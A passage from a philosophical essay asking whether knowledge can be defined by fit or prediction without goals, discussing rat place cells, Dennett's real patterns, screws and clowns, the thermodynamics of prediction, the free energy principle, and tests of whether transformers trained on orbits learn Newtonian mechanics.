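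Shea's main example of a correspondence that passes is in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location, such as the top right corner of an arena. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, though the cells aren't laid out in the brain like the places in the arena. When the rat is resting or about to move, the cells fire in sequences that match routes through the arena, some of which lead to places where the rat has found food before. The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan their routes. To keep the example simple, Shea supposes that the rat picks the shortest sequence and follows the corresponding route.

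Here V is co-activation, the tendency of one cell to set off another, and H is nearness in space. The rat's processing is sensitive to co-activation but not to the cells' colour or their position in the tissue. Counting only the relations that processing is sensitive to excludes most of Newman's arbitrary relations on the brain's side of the correspondence, without mentioning a goal. An observer could establish this sensitivity by changing the connections between cells and seeing whether later processing changed.

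The second condition is harder to state without goals. Even if differences in brightness between places in the arena matched the pattern of co-activation better than distances did, Shea would still say that the cells represent distance, because distance directly explains how the rat gets to its food, while brightness could explain this only by varying with distance. "Significance" is relative to the rat's task functions, which are roughly the outcomes that it reliably brings about and that selection, learning or its own survival has maintained. Someone who knew all about the cells and the arena, but not what the rat was supposed to achieve, would have no reason to prefer one physical relation to the other.

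*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) argues that similarity between a map and its target counts only when it is causally relevant to success. This suggests that asking what a rat does cannot replace asking whether it succeeds. The paper proposes a test in which the co-activation of a rat's place cells is altered in a familiar maze, so that the pattern matches the maze less well. If the rat relies on the match, it should get worse at finding food, by an amount that depends on how much the match has deteriorated. A thermostat would fail this test. The shapes of its metal strip mirror the order of the temperatures, but an engineer could scramble that order without harm, provided that each shape still switched the heating correctly.

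An obvious objection is that the experimenter changes only the rat's brain, so the brain's structure must cause the change in behaviour, not its similarity to anything. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that the brain's structure explains where the rat goes, but whether going there is a success also depends on the maze. The same alteration might help the rat in a different maze. This seems a good defence of the causal role of similarity, but it depends on a notion of success, since the match with the world has no separate effect on the rat's movements. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski define success by the function of the mechanism, in this case navigation. If success meant staying away from the food, a distorted map might do better than an accurate one.

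Dependence on functions also affects what an observer could detect. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner had a model of human psychology. Its planning might well be sensitive to relations inside the model before it acted on any of them, so the model could meet the first condition. But the robot's function is to clean floors, and it isn't clear that human psychology is significant for that. If it isn't, the model that worries the owner wouldn't be an exploitable correspondence until the robot acquired another function.

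### The best-fitting mapping

Real correspondences are never exact, and Shea allows for approximate ones, but he rejects any rule that always picks the most accurate mapping. Under such a rule, a map would be about whatever it fitted best, and its errors would be the features that still didn't match, so nobody would need to mention success. In *Teleosemantics!*, the AI researcher Abram Demski also argues that the best fit can't be what gives a map its meaning, using the example of someone sliding and turning a semi-transparent map over the ground until it lines up as well as possible.

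One of his reasons is that many good matches are accidental. A crack in a plate may follow the course of the Danube more closely than a child's drawing of the river does, but only the drawing is about the Danube, even if it looks more like the Rhine.

Demski also thinks that the theory deals badly with false beliefs, because if someone had enough of them, there would be no satisfactory fit and the beliefs would lose their meaning. In Demski's example, a blindfolded person who believes they are in London when they are in Paris could have a detailed mental map of their surroundings that is entirely wrong. A defender of best fit can reply that years of more accurate beliefs anchor the interpretation. Demski considers this reply but doubts that the accurate beliefs must outweigh the false ones.

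The reply seems fairly good in the case he describes. If the person knows London well, their map fits London, and the one large error is where they have placed themselves on it. The reply is weaker when the person has less prior knowledge to tie the map to a place. Suppose a woman arrives in Paris knowing fifty facts about the city, and a guide leads her around blindfolded and invents five hundred details that happen to be true of Lyon and not of Paris. If all her beliefs about "this city" count equally, the best fit is Lyon. She would then have five hundred true beliefs about a place she has never visited, and her fifty old beliefs about Paris would have become beliefs about Lyon, many of them false. This can happen because, on this theory, the meaning of one part of a map depends on all the other parts, which Demski finds unfortunate.

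The defender could give extra weight to beliefs that came from contact with Paris, but then contact, rather than fit, would determine what the beliefs are about. Or the defender could interpret the old and new beliefs separately, but if beliefs can be divided into as many separately interpreted groups as the defender likes, they can be made to fit almost any place.

Demski's other example is a love letter written on a map for lack of blank paper. The handwriting matches nothing on the ground, so the sheet as a whole now fits less well, although the map underneath is as good as before. Ignoring the handwriting would improve the fit, but so would ignoring a reef drawn in the wrong place, and the reef is a mistake about the coast while the letter isn't. The degree of match doesn't distinguish the two cases. They differ because only the reef was drawn to show sailors where it was.

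## Taking part successfully in patterns

Some know-how doesn't seem to involve a map, a record or any other stand-in for the world. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, describes a wit who can make good jokes and spot bad ones but can't tell anyone the rules. People also avoided fallacies long before Aristotle wrote down any principles of logic. An observer might find no description of humour inside the wit, even though he knows how to be funny. Perhaps, then, the observer should look at how well an object interacts with the things around it instead of what it contains.

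A commenter on Flint's post about mutual information suggested a definition of this kind. The commenter advised starting with very simple definitions that apply to any physical object and building up from there. Under the simplest one, an object knows about something if it shares mutual information with it, so the computer's casing counts as having knowledge. The commenter admitted that such definitions have obvious problems. The commenter defined know-how just as broadly, as an object's ability "to participate successfully in patterns". For example, a screw "knows how" to fit threaded holes of the right size, to go further in when turned one way, and to come out when turned the other.

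Flint noted that a screw that fits a hole also shares information with it. The commenter's proposal gave Flint hope of avoiding a definition of goal-directedness, but the commenter then used a goal predicate to define learning. Flint replied that somebody would now have to say what a goal predicate is, and asked whether the commenter knew how.

It is no objection to the proposal that screws don't really know anything. The commenter meant to let them in, and planned to reach richer kinds of knowledge later by adding conditions. What matters here is whether the definition of know-how works without a goal. Nobody in the exchange spelled out an argument that it does, but it would presumably run like this:

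1. Whether some data contain a pattern doesn't depend on anyone's interests.
2. Whether an object takes part in a pattern is a physical question.
3. An object that takes part in a pattern thereby takes part in it successfully.
4. So we can define know-how, as the ability to take part successfully in patterns, without mentioning goals.

### Patterns and short descriptions

Dennett (1991) defines "pattern" precisely in *Real Patterns*. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which made five black bars, but he let random noise change some of the dots. One way to send such a picture to a friend is to list the colour of each dot in order, which takes 900 bits. This method works for any picture. A picture has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the list.

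Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the bars, and 9 of the 900 dots are wrong. Each wrong dot's position is a number from 1 to 900, which fits into 10 bits, so the whole description takes about 190 bits instead of 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing their positions would take 2,250 bits, but the shortest code for them takes only about 730. Adding the bars brings the total to about 830, slightly less than 900, so there is still a pattern. If half the dots are wrong, including the bars doesn't make the description any shorter. One of Dennett's pictures came from the same program as the others but had so much noise that nobody could see the bars, and he declines to say that the pattern is still there.

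A pattern can exist even if nobody has found the shorter description of it. If we rewrote the dots as a string of letters and digits, each standing for four dots, most people would see no bars in it, but the pattern would still exist. Naming one picture "F" and sending just the letter doesn't count as a shorter description. Dennett points out that the name has to belong to a system that can name every possible picture. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of those, so some of the names would be as long as the list of dots.

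The definition applies equally well to a screw. Suppose a screw goes one millimetre deeper with each full clockwise turn, and someone records its angle and depth a thousand times while turning it back and forth. One short rule can replace the thousand depth measurements, because it gives the depth from the number of turns.

### Taking part and succeeding

On this definition, patterns are largely but not entirely independent of our interests. Dennett thinks the idea of a pattern has a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern must be recognisable in principle. Our interests also determine what a description has to preserve. Sometimes we want every dot to be right, sometimes only the proportion of errors, and sometimes just the bars. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* observes that random data become easy to compress if we only want to reproduce their statistics, since anyone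 can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. But once we have chosen the data and how accurate the description must be, it is a mathematical fact whether a shorter one exists. This is probably objective enough for an observer of the shipping container.

Taking part in a pattern seems to be physical too. In the Game of Life, a "glider" is a group of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. An "eater" is a group of cells that can destroy a glider in four steps and then return to its original shape. An observer could remove the eater and watch the glider carry on, which would show that the eater plays a part in destroying it. An ability also covers what an object would do in other circumstances, but the observer can test those too, for example by trying a screw in many different holes. She has to choose which trials to run, but she doesn't need to mention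 a goal.

Some patterns are harder to describe without mentioning a goal. Dennett explains that a large enough arrangement of cells in the Game of Life could play chess against itself. Working out its next move cell by cell would mean following a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could predict the move by asking which one was best, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. The arrangement is still physical, but the short description assumes that it is trying to win. If Flint's observer refused to mention goals, she might therefore lose the shortest description of the regions she is looking for.

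The main problem, however, is the claim that taking part is enough for success. The glider takes part in the four steps that destroy it just as much as the eater does. The rule for the cells applies to both in the same way, even though names like "eater" and "prey" suggest that one has done better. Saying that the eater succeeds because it survives would make survival the goal predicate.

A stripped screw raises the same problem. Its thread has worn away, so it turns in the hole without going deeper. It follows the rule that its depth stays the same after every turn, which is even shorter than the good screw's rule, and it does so just as reliably. A pebble at rest follows a similar rule without being turned. If taking part in a pattern is enough for success, the stripped screw and the pebble also succeed. A screw could then never lose its know-how through wear, because it would only exchange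 one pattern for another, and the word "successfully" would add nothing to the definition.

A defender could reply that the stripped screw fails to take part in the good screw's pattern, in which the depth increases by a millimetre with each turn. This is true, and we can check it without mentioning a goal. But the good screw also fails to take part in the stripped screw's pattern. If we treat the two patterns alike, we only have a list of what each screw does, and if we prefer the first, "the depth increases by a millimetre with each turn" becomes a goal predicate.

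A close fit isn't enough to show know-how. A puddle fits every dent in its hole, much better than most screws fit theirs, and the same water would fit any other hole equally well. If know-how were just the ability to fit holes, water would have more of it than any screw. A wood screw driven into a solid plank also ends up fitting its hole perfectly, because it cuts the thread as it goes in. The screw and the wood then fit each other equally well, so the definition gives us no reason to credit one with know-how and not the other. A carpenter would say the screw is better than the puddle because it can hold up a shelf, but that judges the screw by the carpenter's goal.

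In a 1965 passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle argues that theories of thought and perception phrased like chemistry or mechanics necessarily leave out the purpose in what we do. He says that only actions, not mere reactions, can succeed or fail. He was writing about people, but a screw going in when someone turns it looks like a clear case of a mere reaction.

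### The clock and the clown

Something may meet an agreed standard of success and still lack skill. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, and nearly everyone would agree on what that means, but Ryle denied that this makes the clock intelligent or skilled. He thought a skilled performer has to apply standards as well as meet them, which includes being ready to notice and correct mistakes.

His example of a clown shows how little of this may be visible in a single performance. The clown trips and tumbles like a clumsy man, but on purpose, after a lot of rehearsal, where the children can see him, and without hurting himself. A film of the two falls might show no difference. The clown's skill is a disposition, so it concerns what he would do as well as what he does. Ryle doesn't think it lies in a hidden act of planning in the clown's head. Planning can itself be clever or stupid, so if every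 clever act needed clever planning beforehand, that planning would need clever planning of its own, and so on without end.

An observer could test for this disposition by moving the children to the other side of the ring or replacing the sawdust with concrete. The clown would change where and how he fell, and the clumsy man presumably wouldn't. But the changes look like skill only to someone who notices that they keep the fall visible to the children and the clown unhurt. So the clown is goal-directed in at least the minimal sense, because he tends towards the same outcome in varied circumstances.

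This minimal sense doesn't capture what Ryle had in mind. A radio-controlled clock regularly compares itself with a time signal and corrects its errors, but few people would call it more skilled than a clock without a receiver. One could answer that the engineers apply the standard and the clock only follows their design. That seems reasonable, but then we need to know what would make a standard the clock's own.

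In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) rejects Ryle's view and holds that skilled action manifests knowledge of facts. A surgeon uses her scalpel with skill only if she is exercising her knowledge of how to do the procedure, which Stanley takes to be knowledge of facts. His account would exclude the clock and probably the screw. But an observer who adopted it would have to find something that knows facts before she could find any know-how, so starting from fit wouldn't help her.

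### Learning and accessible information

The commenter defines learning explicitly in terms of a goal. An object learns, relative to a goal predicate, if experience tends to increase the "measure" of the situations in which it satisfies that predicate. This measure is roughly the share of situations, perhaps with some weighted more than others, though the commenter admitted that the mathematics was vague.

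Suppose a new pair of boots gives its owner blisters on five walks out of ten, and a month later on only one walk out of ten. For the predicate "the owner comes home without blisters", the boots' success rate has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, so by this definition they have learned. But the seams have started to leak during the same month, so for the predicate "the owner comes home with dry feet", the same experience has made the boots worse. The boots' physical properties do not determine whether they have improved overall.

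The commenter then used this idea to separate useful information from mere traces. Information that an object gains about something outside itself is accessible, relative to a goal predicate, if it makes the object better at satisfying that predicate. For example, the mechanical arm from the shipping container gets the object 25 per cent of the time without any record. The record that gives neighbouring places raises this to 100 per cent, while the one that confuses distant places raises it only to 50 per cent, so the same 2 bits are more accessible in the first record than in the second.

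This definition improves on mutual information. The light that reaches the casing doesn't help the computer do anything, so we can exclude the traces it leaves. The definition also suggests how calculation can add to knowledge, because working something out may raise the rate of success even when it adds no shared information.

But the definition works only if we restrict the predicates. The commenter's example was an event that slightly rearranges a sleeper's cells without her noticing. The commenter wrote that this information isn't accessible relative to any "significant" goal predicate that her learning tracks. Without the word "significant", the claim would be false. One possible predicate is "the casing has broken bonds on the side that faces the object". Light from the object makes the casing more likely to satisfy it, so the casing has learned relative to this predicate. This is a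 ridiculous goal, but the definition doesn't explain why we should ignore it.

### Averaging over every predicate

In the simplest case, we can't avoid choosing a predicate by averaging over all of them. A short calculation illustrates why, though neither Flint nor the commenter carried it out.

Suppose a trial can end in k different ways. A predicate labels each of the k outcomes a success or a failure, so there are 2ᵏ possible predicates. Now pick any one outcome. A predicate that labels it a success can label the other k − 1 outcomes in any way, so there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ such predicates. The share of predicates that the outcome satisfies is therefore

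2ᵏ⁻¹ / 2ᵏ = 1/2

For example, a screw may end a trial deeper in its hole than before, less deep, or at the same depth. These three outcomes give eight predicates, each accepting a different set of outcomes. Every outcome satisfies four of them. "Deeper" satisfies the predicate that accepts only "deeper", the two that accept "deeper" and one other outcome, and the one that accepts everything. If every predicate counts equally, a good screw that goes deeper, a stripped screw that stays at the same depth, and a pebble lying in the hole are equally successful, because each satisfies half the predicates.

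The average is still 1/2 when the outcome depends on chance, because an outcome with probability p contributes p/2 and the probabilities add up to 1. Learning only makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, so it can't raise the average. Every predicate has an opposite, and any improvement in the boots' score on "comes home without blisters" lowers their score on "comes home with blisters" by the same amount.

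This calculation assumes that the object's behaviour is independent of the predicate we judge it by, which isn't true when a carpenter has a screwdriver. She can make a good screw go deeper, bring it out a little or leave it alone, depending on what she wants. She can satisfy seven of the eight predicates, all except the one that no outcome satisfies. With a screw that won't move in either direction, she can satisfy only four. In general, someone who can bring about any of m of the k possible outcomes can satisfy 2ᵏ − 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ predicates. So the good screw does have an advantage, even with equal weights, when somebody can decide what to do with it. This may be part of why Flint's alien artifact seems to contain knowledge whatever its finders are trying to do.

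The advantage depends on the carpenter having a goal and acting on it. The commenter seems to have had something similar in mind, and imagined a goal predicate being "active" in an agent, with a "translation system" that unpacks information into whatever the predicate requires. But to use this measure on an unfamiliar region of the container, we would have to know what makes a predicate active there. The measure also depends more on versatility than on fit, since a lump of clay leaves its owner with more options than a key that fits a lock.

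### Simple patterns and common patterns

If a screw and a pebble are to differ in fit without such a user, some predicates must count for more than others. Simple ones are the obvious candidates, since when k is large, most of the 2ᵏ predicates would be long, arbitrary lists of outcomes that we could discount without loss. *Really Real Patterns* (2022), which develops Dennett's idea, offers a criterion of this sort. It argues that when a physical system properly instantiates a pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation that reveals it. This should exclude many far-fetched patterns, but it tests which patterns a system contains, and we still need to know whether simplicity can determine which ones count as success.

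Suppose each additional bit in a predicate's shortest description halves its weight. But the opposite of a simple predicate is nearly as simple, since it needs only the word "not". If "not" adds one bit, each simple predicate outweighs its opposite by two to one. An object that satisfied all the simpler members of these pairs would average 2/3, and an object that satisfied none of them would average 1/3. Even this modest difference depends on the language. One language may have a short word for "tight" and express "loose" as "not tight", while another does the reverse. The choice of language usually matters little for long descriptions, because a translation manual adds only a fixed number of bits, but here a single bit determines which of two screws counts as successful.

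Weighting patterns by simplicity also favours objects that do very little. "It stays where it is" is about as simple as a pattern gets, and the pebble satisfies it perfectly. Riding a bicycle involves constant small corrections that take much longer to describe, so a bicycle lying on the ground might score higher than one with a competent rider.

Patterns could be weighted by how common they are or how reliably they continue. McAllister reports that Dennett proposed projectability, as well as economy of description, to separate real patterns from spurious ones. A pattern is projectable if we can expect to find it in new data. This is a sensible test of whether a pattern is real, but the pebble's pattern passes it easily, since the pebble will almost certainly be in the same place tomorrow.

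Counting how often a pattern occurs also gives odd results. People learning to ride a bicycle often fall off, but that doesn't make falling off a success. A bicycle's left pedal usually has a left-handed thread, which is much rarer than a right-handed one but fits its hole just as well. We also have to choose where to count, since threaded holes are common in a workshop and almost unknown in a forest. If we choose the workshop because people use screws there, we have let their goals decide the weights.

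Dennett's own discussion suggests a different source. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on a simple pattern with a lot of noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer errors. Brown claims his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less work. Dennett sees no need to declare either of them wrong. Which pattern is better may depend on how quickly someone can recognise it, how dangerous mistakes are, and how much effort they can spare.

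He adds that we don't usually make these choices ourselves, because evolution has built them into our senses and cultural evolution into our common-sense picture of the world. An observer could in principle trace that history, so the weights need not be arbitrary. But they come from what helped or harmed particular creatures, not from the patterns alone.

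## Knowledge as prediction

Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series, but they could have compared their patterns by counting correct guesses instead of winnings. This suggests another definition of fit, in which a system knows its environment to the extent that its present state predicts what the environment will do next. A tide table contains knowledge of the harbour because anyone who reads it today can tell when high tide will be tomorrow.

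We can express this idea in bits. Write s for the state of the system and x for its input from the surroundings, with a subscript for the time. The system's memory is the information its state holds about the input it has already received, and its predictive power is the information the same state holds about the next input:

memory = I(sₜ; xₜ)

predictive power = I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁)

Suppose a lamp is red or blue, each half the time, and keeps its colour from one minute to the next with probability 0.9. A switch copies the colour every minute, so its memory is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's state still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's next colour, which is the entropy of a 90 to 10 chance. The switch's predictive power is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits of its memory are about the lamp's past and don't help predict its future.

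The distinction helps with the data recorder, which has at least as much predictive power as the machine that builds a model and deletes its images, but also keeps a great deal that predicts nothing. *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (2016) considers the information that the whole past of a process holds about its whole future. If the statistics of the process don't change over time, this quantity grows more slowly than the record, so the share of the recording that is useful for prediction shrinks as the recording gets longer. A measure that penalises useless memory can therefore score the model higher than the recording, which plain mutual information never did.

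Defining knowledge as predictive power would also attribute knowledge to wallpaper. If people usually hang a picture back in its old place, the dark rectangle it left on the wallpaper predicts where it will be tomorrow. The definition doesn't distinguish correct readings from incorrect ones either. A barometer with its scale upside down has as much predictive power as a correct one, because predictive power depends on what someone who knew the statistics could work out from the needle, not on whether the reading is true.

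### The price of nostalgia

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, connected useless memory to wasted energy. They consider a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, while a changing signal acts on it. Each time the signal changes, it does work on the system. The system then responds by changing its state and exchanging heat with the surroundings. Some of the work is lost for good, and on average this loss is

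W = k_B T × (memory − predictive power)

where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and one bit counts as about 0.69. Still and colleagues call the quantity in brackets "useless nostalgia".

The work we could still recover from the system depends on its average energy minus k_B T times our uncertainty about its state when we know the signal. The system's state stays the same while the signal changes, so the work done equals the change in average energy. When we subtract the change in recoverable work from the work done, the energy terms cancel, leaving k_B T times the increase in uncertainty. Our uncertainty increases because we can infer less about the state from the new signal than from the old one, and the increase equals the memory minus the predictive power.

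The switch wastes about a third of k_B T each minute. This is small even compared with the energy released by a single molecule of ATP, which fuels many of the machines in a cell and releases about 20 k_B T.

Still and colleagues conclude that any system built to keep a memory of its environment must be predictive if it is to use energy as efficiently as possible. The conclusion depends on both memory and efficiency. A pebble whose state ignores the signal has no memory, and so no nonpredictive memory (nostalgia), which means that efficiency alone does not require it to predict. Still and colleagues justify the memory condition by saying that many biological functions require some correspondence between an organism and its environment. That is plausible, but it makes the argument for prediction depend on a prior notion of function.

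The result also assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, whereas most animals affect what they sense next. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) studies agents that act. It defines an agent's memory as maximally predictive when the memory holds all the information in past actions and observations that helps predict the next observation.

### Food or colour

A small memory can't hold everything, so something has to determine what it keeps. Imagine an animal with one bit of memory. Each minute, food is in either the left or the right dish, and a lamp is either red or blue. The food and the lamp are independent, and each has a 0.9 probability of staying the same from one minute to the next. The animal uses its memory to choose a dish for the next minute. It could store the side the food was on, the colour of the lamp, or whether the two "match", counting left with red and right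 with blue as matches.

| What the bit stores | Memory | Predictive power | Food found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the food | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Colour of the lamp | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 50% |
| Whether they match | 1 bit | 0.32 bits | 50% |

Predictive power is a reason not to store whether the two signals match, because the match changes whenever exactly one of them changes. But it gives no reason to store food rather than colour. Energy use doesn't distinguish them either, since each wastes 0.47 bits. An animal that remembers the colour will miss half its meals, even though it predicts as well as one that remembers the food.

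Prediction doesn't track what matters to an animal, even if food has further effects that the animal will sense, such as hunger later on. Those effects may mean that remembering the food predicts more for real animals, but we can make the lamp's colour equally predictive. If we add a second lamp that repeats the first one's colour a minute later, the stored colour predicts the second lamp perfectly, and its predictive power rises to a full bit. Remembering the food can then predict no more than remembering the colour does, even though the colour has no effect on the animal's hunger.

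An unlimited predictor doesn't have to choose. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is the usual ideal. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length, and averages the programs' predictions. If some computable process generates the observations, the predictions converge on the best possible ones. The choice of programming language affects only how many mistakes it makes on the way, so it matters less here than it did when we weighted goal predicates. But no computer can carry out the full procedure, and anything that can exist in the shipping container will have to leave something out. (There are also proofs that an agent must contain a predictive model if it can reach enough different goals, but they start from goals.)

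### Free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle connects prediction with an organism's continued existence. Mann and Pain explain it for philosophers of biology in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* (2022).

It starts with a boundary called a Markov blanket. Suppose drivers who wear coats have more accidents, but only because people wear coats in the rain and rain causes accidents. Once we know whether it is raining, knowing whether a driver is wearing a coat doesn't help us predict an accident. The rain screens off coats from accidents, and a Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside in the same way. A bacterium's membrane is roughly such a blanket, if we ignore long-range forces. The blanket has sensory parts, which the outside affects, and active parts, which affect the outside.

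The system must also last. A drop of ink in water soon loses its boundary, but a bacterium keeps returning to a limited range of states, partly by acting on its surroundings. While it lasts, its inner states vary with conditions outside. An observer can treat each inner state as representing a set of probabilities about those conditions, which Friston calls an implicit model.

The quantity to be minimised depends on this model. An observation o is surprising if the model gives it a low probability p(o), and its surprise is −log p(o). The organism can't easily calculate this, because it would have to add up every possible cause of the observation. Free energy is easier to work with. If q gives the organism's current probabilities for the causes c, then

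F = D[q(c) ‖ p(c | o)] − log p(o)

The term D measures how far q is from the probabilities that the model implies after the observation. D is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that this free energy is formally related to the free energy of thermodynamics, which is a physical energy, but isn't the same thing.

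In an invented example, a lizard's model has it in the sun 80 per cent of the time, with warm skin 90 per cent of the time in the sun and 20 per cent of the time in the shade. Its skin now feels cold. The model gives this a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the surprise is 2.06 bits. If the lizard still puts the chance that it is in the sun at 80 per cent, its free energy is 2.72 bits. Lowering that estimate to a third, the probability the model implies when its skin is cold, reduces the free energy to 2.06 bits. Revising the estimate again can't reduce it further, but the lizard can do so by running into the sun to warm its skin. Warm skin has a probability of 0.76 and a surprise of only 0.40 bits.

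The lizard therefore revises its estimate to suit the world when it perceives, and changes the world to suit its model when it acts. Predictive processing, a closely related theory of the brain, describes a mechanism for both. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the errors. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) extends this to movement. The brain predicts the signals the eye muscles will send once the eye has turned, and reflexes turn the eye until the error disappears.

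### The dark room

If organisms act to reduce surprise, it isn't obvious why they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, takes the limited appeal of doing so as evidence that perception and action do more than reduce surprise. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) acknowledges that an agent which adapted only by minimising surprise would stay in the room, even if other places were better for its survival.

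Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that organisms expect the conditions they live in. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same point by distinguishing surprise as such from surprise given a particular model. Natural selection can build expectations into the model, such as an aversion to dehydration, and most animals would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not be surprised. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers the hypothesis that evolution favoured humans who left dark rooms, but calls it uncertain.

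The reply answers the objection, but these expectations look very much like goals. People give up ordinary expectations when the evidence goes against them. Someone waiting for the nine o'clock train will stop expecting it if the platform is still empty at ten. A man lost in a desert has had days of evidence that he will be thirsty, but that evidence doesn't weaken whatever makes him look for water. The expectation stays fixed and he tries to change the world to match it, which is how a goal works.

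Any goal can also be written as an expectation. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to satisfying a chosen goal predicate, success has a surprise of about 0.01 bits and failure at least 6.6, so an agent that reduces surprise will pursue that goal. If the lizard's model had given an 80 per cent probability to being in the shade, cold skin would have been less surprising than warm skin, and reducing surprise would have kept the lizard in the shade. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls the result of minimising free energy without preferences an "epistemic fit" between agent and environment, and the result with preferences a "pragmatic fit". Only pragmatic fit would give the animal with one bit of memory a reason to remember the food.

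How often a state occurs is no better a guide to success for lizards than it was for people falling off bicycles. An observer could record where lizards spend their time, and the record would be a plain physical fact, but someone would still have to choose which states count as expected. Most wild monkeys carry parasites for much of their lives, yet they spend hours grooming. If we leave parasites out of the expected states because they are bad for monkeys, we have used something other than frequency. Mann and Pain describe the states an organism keeps returning to as "beneficial to its ongoing success", and the word "success" may already assume a goal.

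### Stones and governors

Another objection is that the principle covers far too much. Mann and Pain accept that any two correlated systems "model" each other in the implicit sense. The places where drivers wear coats could model where cars crash. By this standard, a stone on a beach also has a model, because it has a surface, its inner temperature varies with the weather, and it keeps returning to much the same range of states for far longer than any bacterium.

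Mann and Pain's version of the principle suggests excluding the stone by requiring that a system's own actions help explain why it lasts. A stone lasts because it is hard, not because of what it does to the beach. An observer could test whether a system meets this requirement by blocking its actions and seeing whether it still lasts as long.

The Watt governor is more difficult because it does act. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how a steam engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used this device as an example of a system that does its job without representations. It doesn't measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. We could still describe the position of the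 balls as an estimate of the engine's speed and the movement of the valve as an action that makes a prediction come true.

Bruineberg and colleagues mention the governor in their criticism of how people use Markov blankets. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary on their paper, replies that the governor *is* a model of its environment from an outside observer's point of view but doesn't *have* one. A brain that uses a model to infer what is causing its sensations does have one, which may allow it to imagine things that aren't there. The commentary proposes that we may say a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions.

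This distinction seems right, but accepting it means giving up on the principle as a definition of knowledge. The blanket, the lasting states and the correlation between inside and outside would then show only that an observer *can* describe the system as a model. The difference between the governor and the brain would lie in how each works inside.

Mann and Pain are interested in how close the principle comes to the philosopher Ruth Millikan's work, which explains what a representation is about by the job it does. She calls such a job a proper function, which is roughly an effect that a thing's predecessors had and that helps explain why the thing exists now. Mann and Pain argue that any system that meets the principle's conditions has a proper function. Earlier stages of the bacterium acted on the water around it, and those actions help explain why the bacterium is still there. They treat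 earlier stages of one bacterium as ancestors of later ones, and agree with a reviewer that this stretches Millikan's definition almost too far.

If we allow the stretch, the two theories also give similar accounts of content. On Millikan's theory, an inner state represents whatever must be true outside the organism for the resulting action to do its job. For instance, a state that sends the bacterium left to feed would represent that there is food on the left. Friston's implicit model also links inner states to outer conditions in a way that helps the organism survive.

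Friston holds that an organism ultimately aims to minimise free energy, while Millikan holds that it aims to reproduce. Mann and Pain note that each theory can treat the other's aim as a means to its own. An organism can still achieve one aim without the other, since a Pacific salmon that spawns and dies has reproduced but no longer returns to its usual states. If Mann and Pain are right, anything that meets the conditions of the free energy principle already has a function, so the principle doesn't describe a kind of fit without functions.

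### Ellipses and forces

Perhaps a good enough predictor must end up grasping how its environment works, whatever it was for. The history of astronomy gives some reason for doubt. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Only later did Newton explain the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

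F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would get from the one to the other. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Its R², a score on which 1 means perfect prediction, was above 0.9999.

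In Newtonian mechanics, a system's state (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines what happens next. A network that relied on the state should treat two orbits alike whenever their states are alike, even in a new task. To test this, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer depended only on the state, trained a separate copy of the network on each set, and examined the copies' answers for other orbits. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

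The team then trained the network to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law when applied to a simpler method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

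In a related test, Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as those on the real one. The network seemed to have kept little more than it needed to predict the next move, which is what we should expect if training rewards only that prediction.

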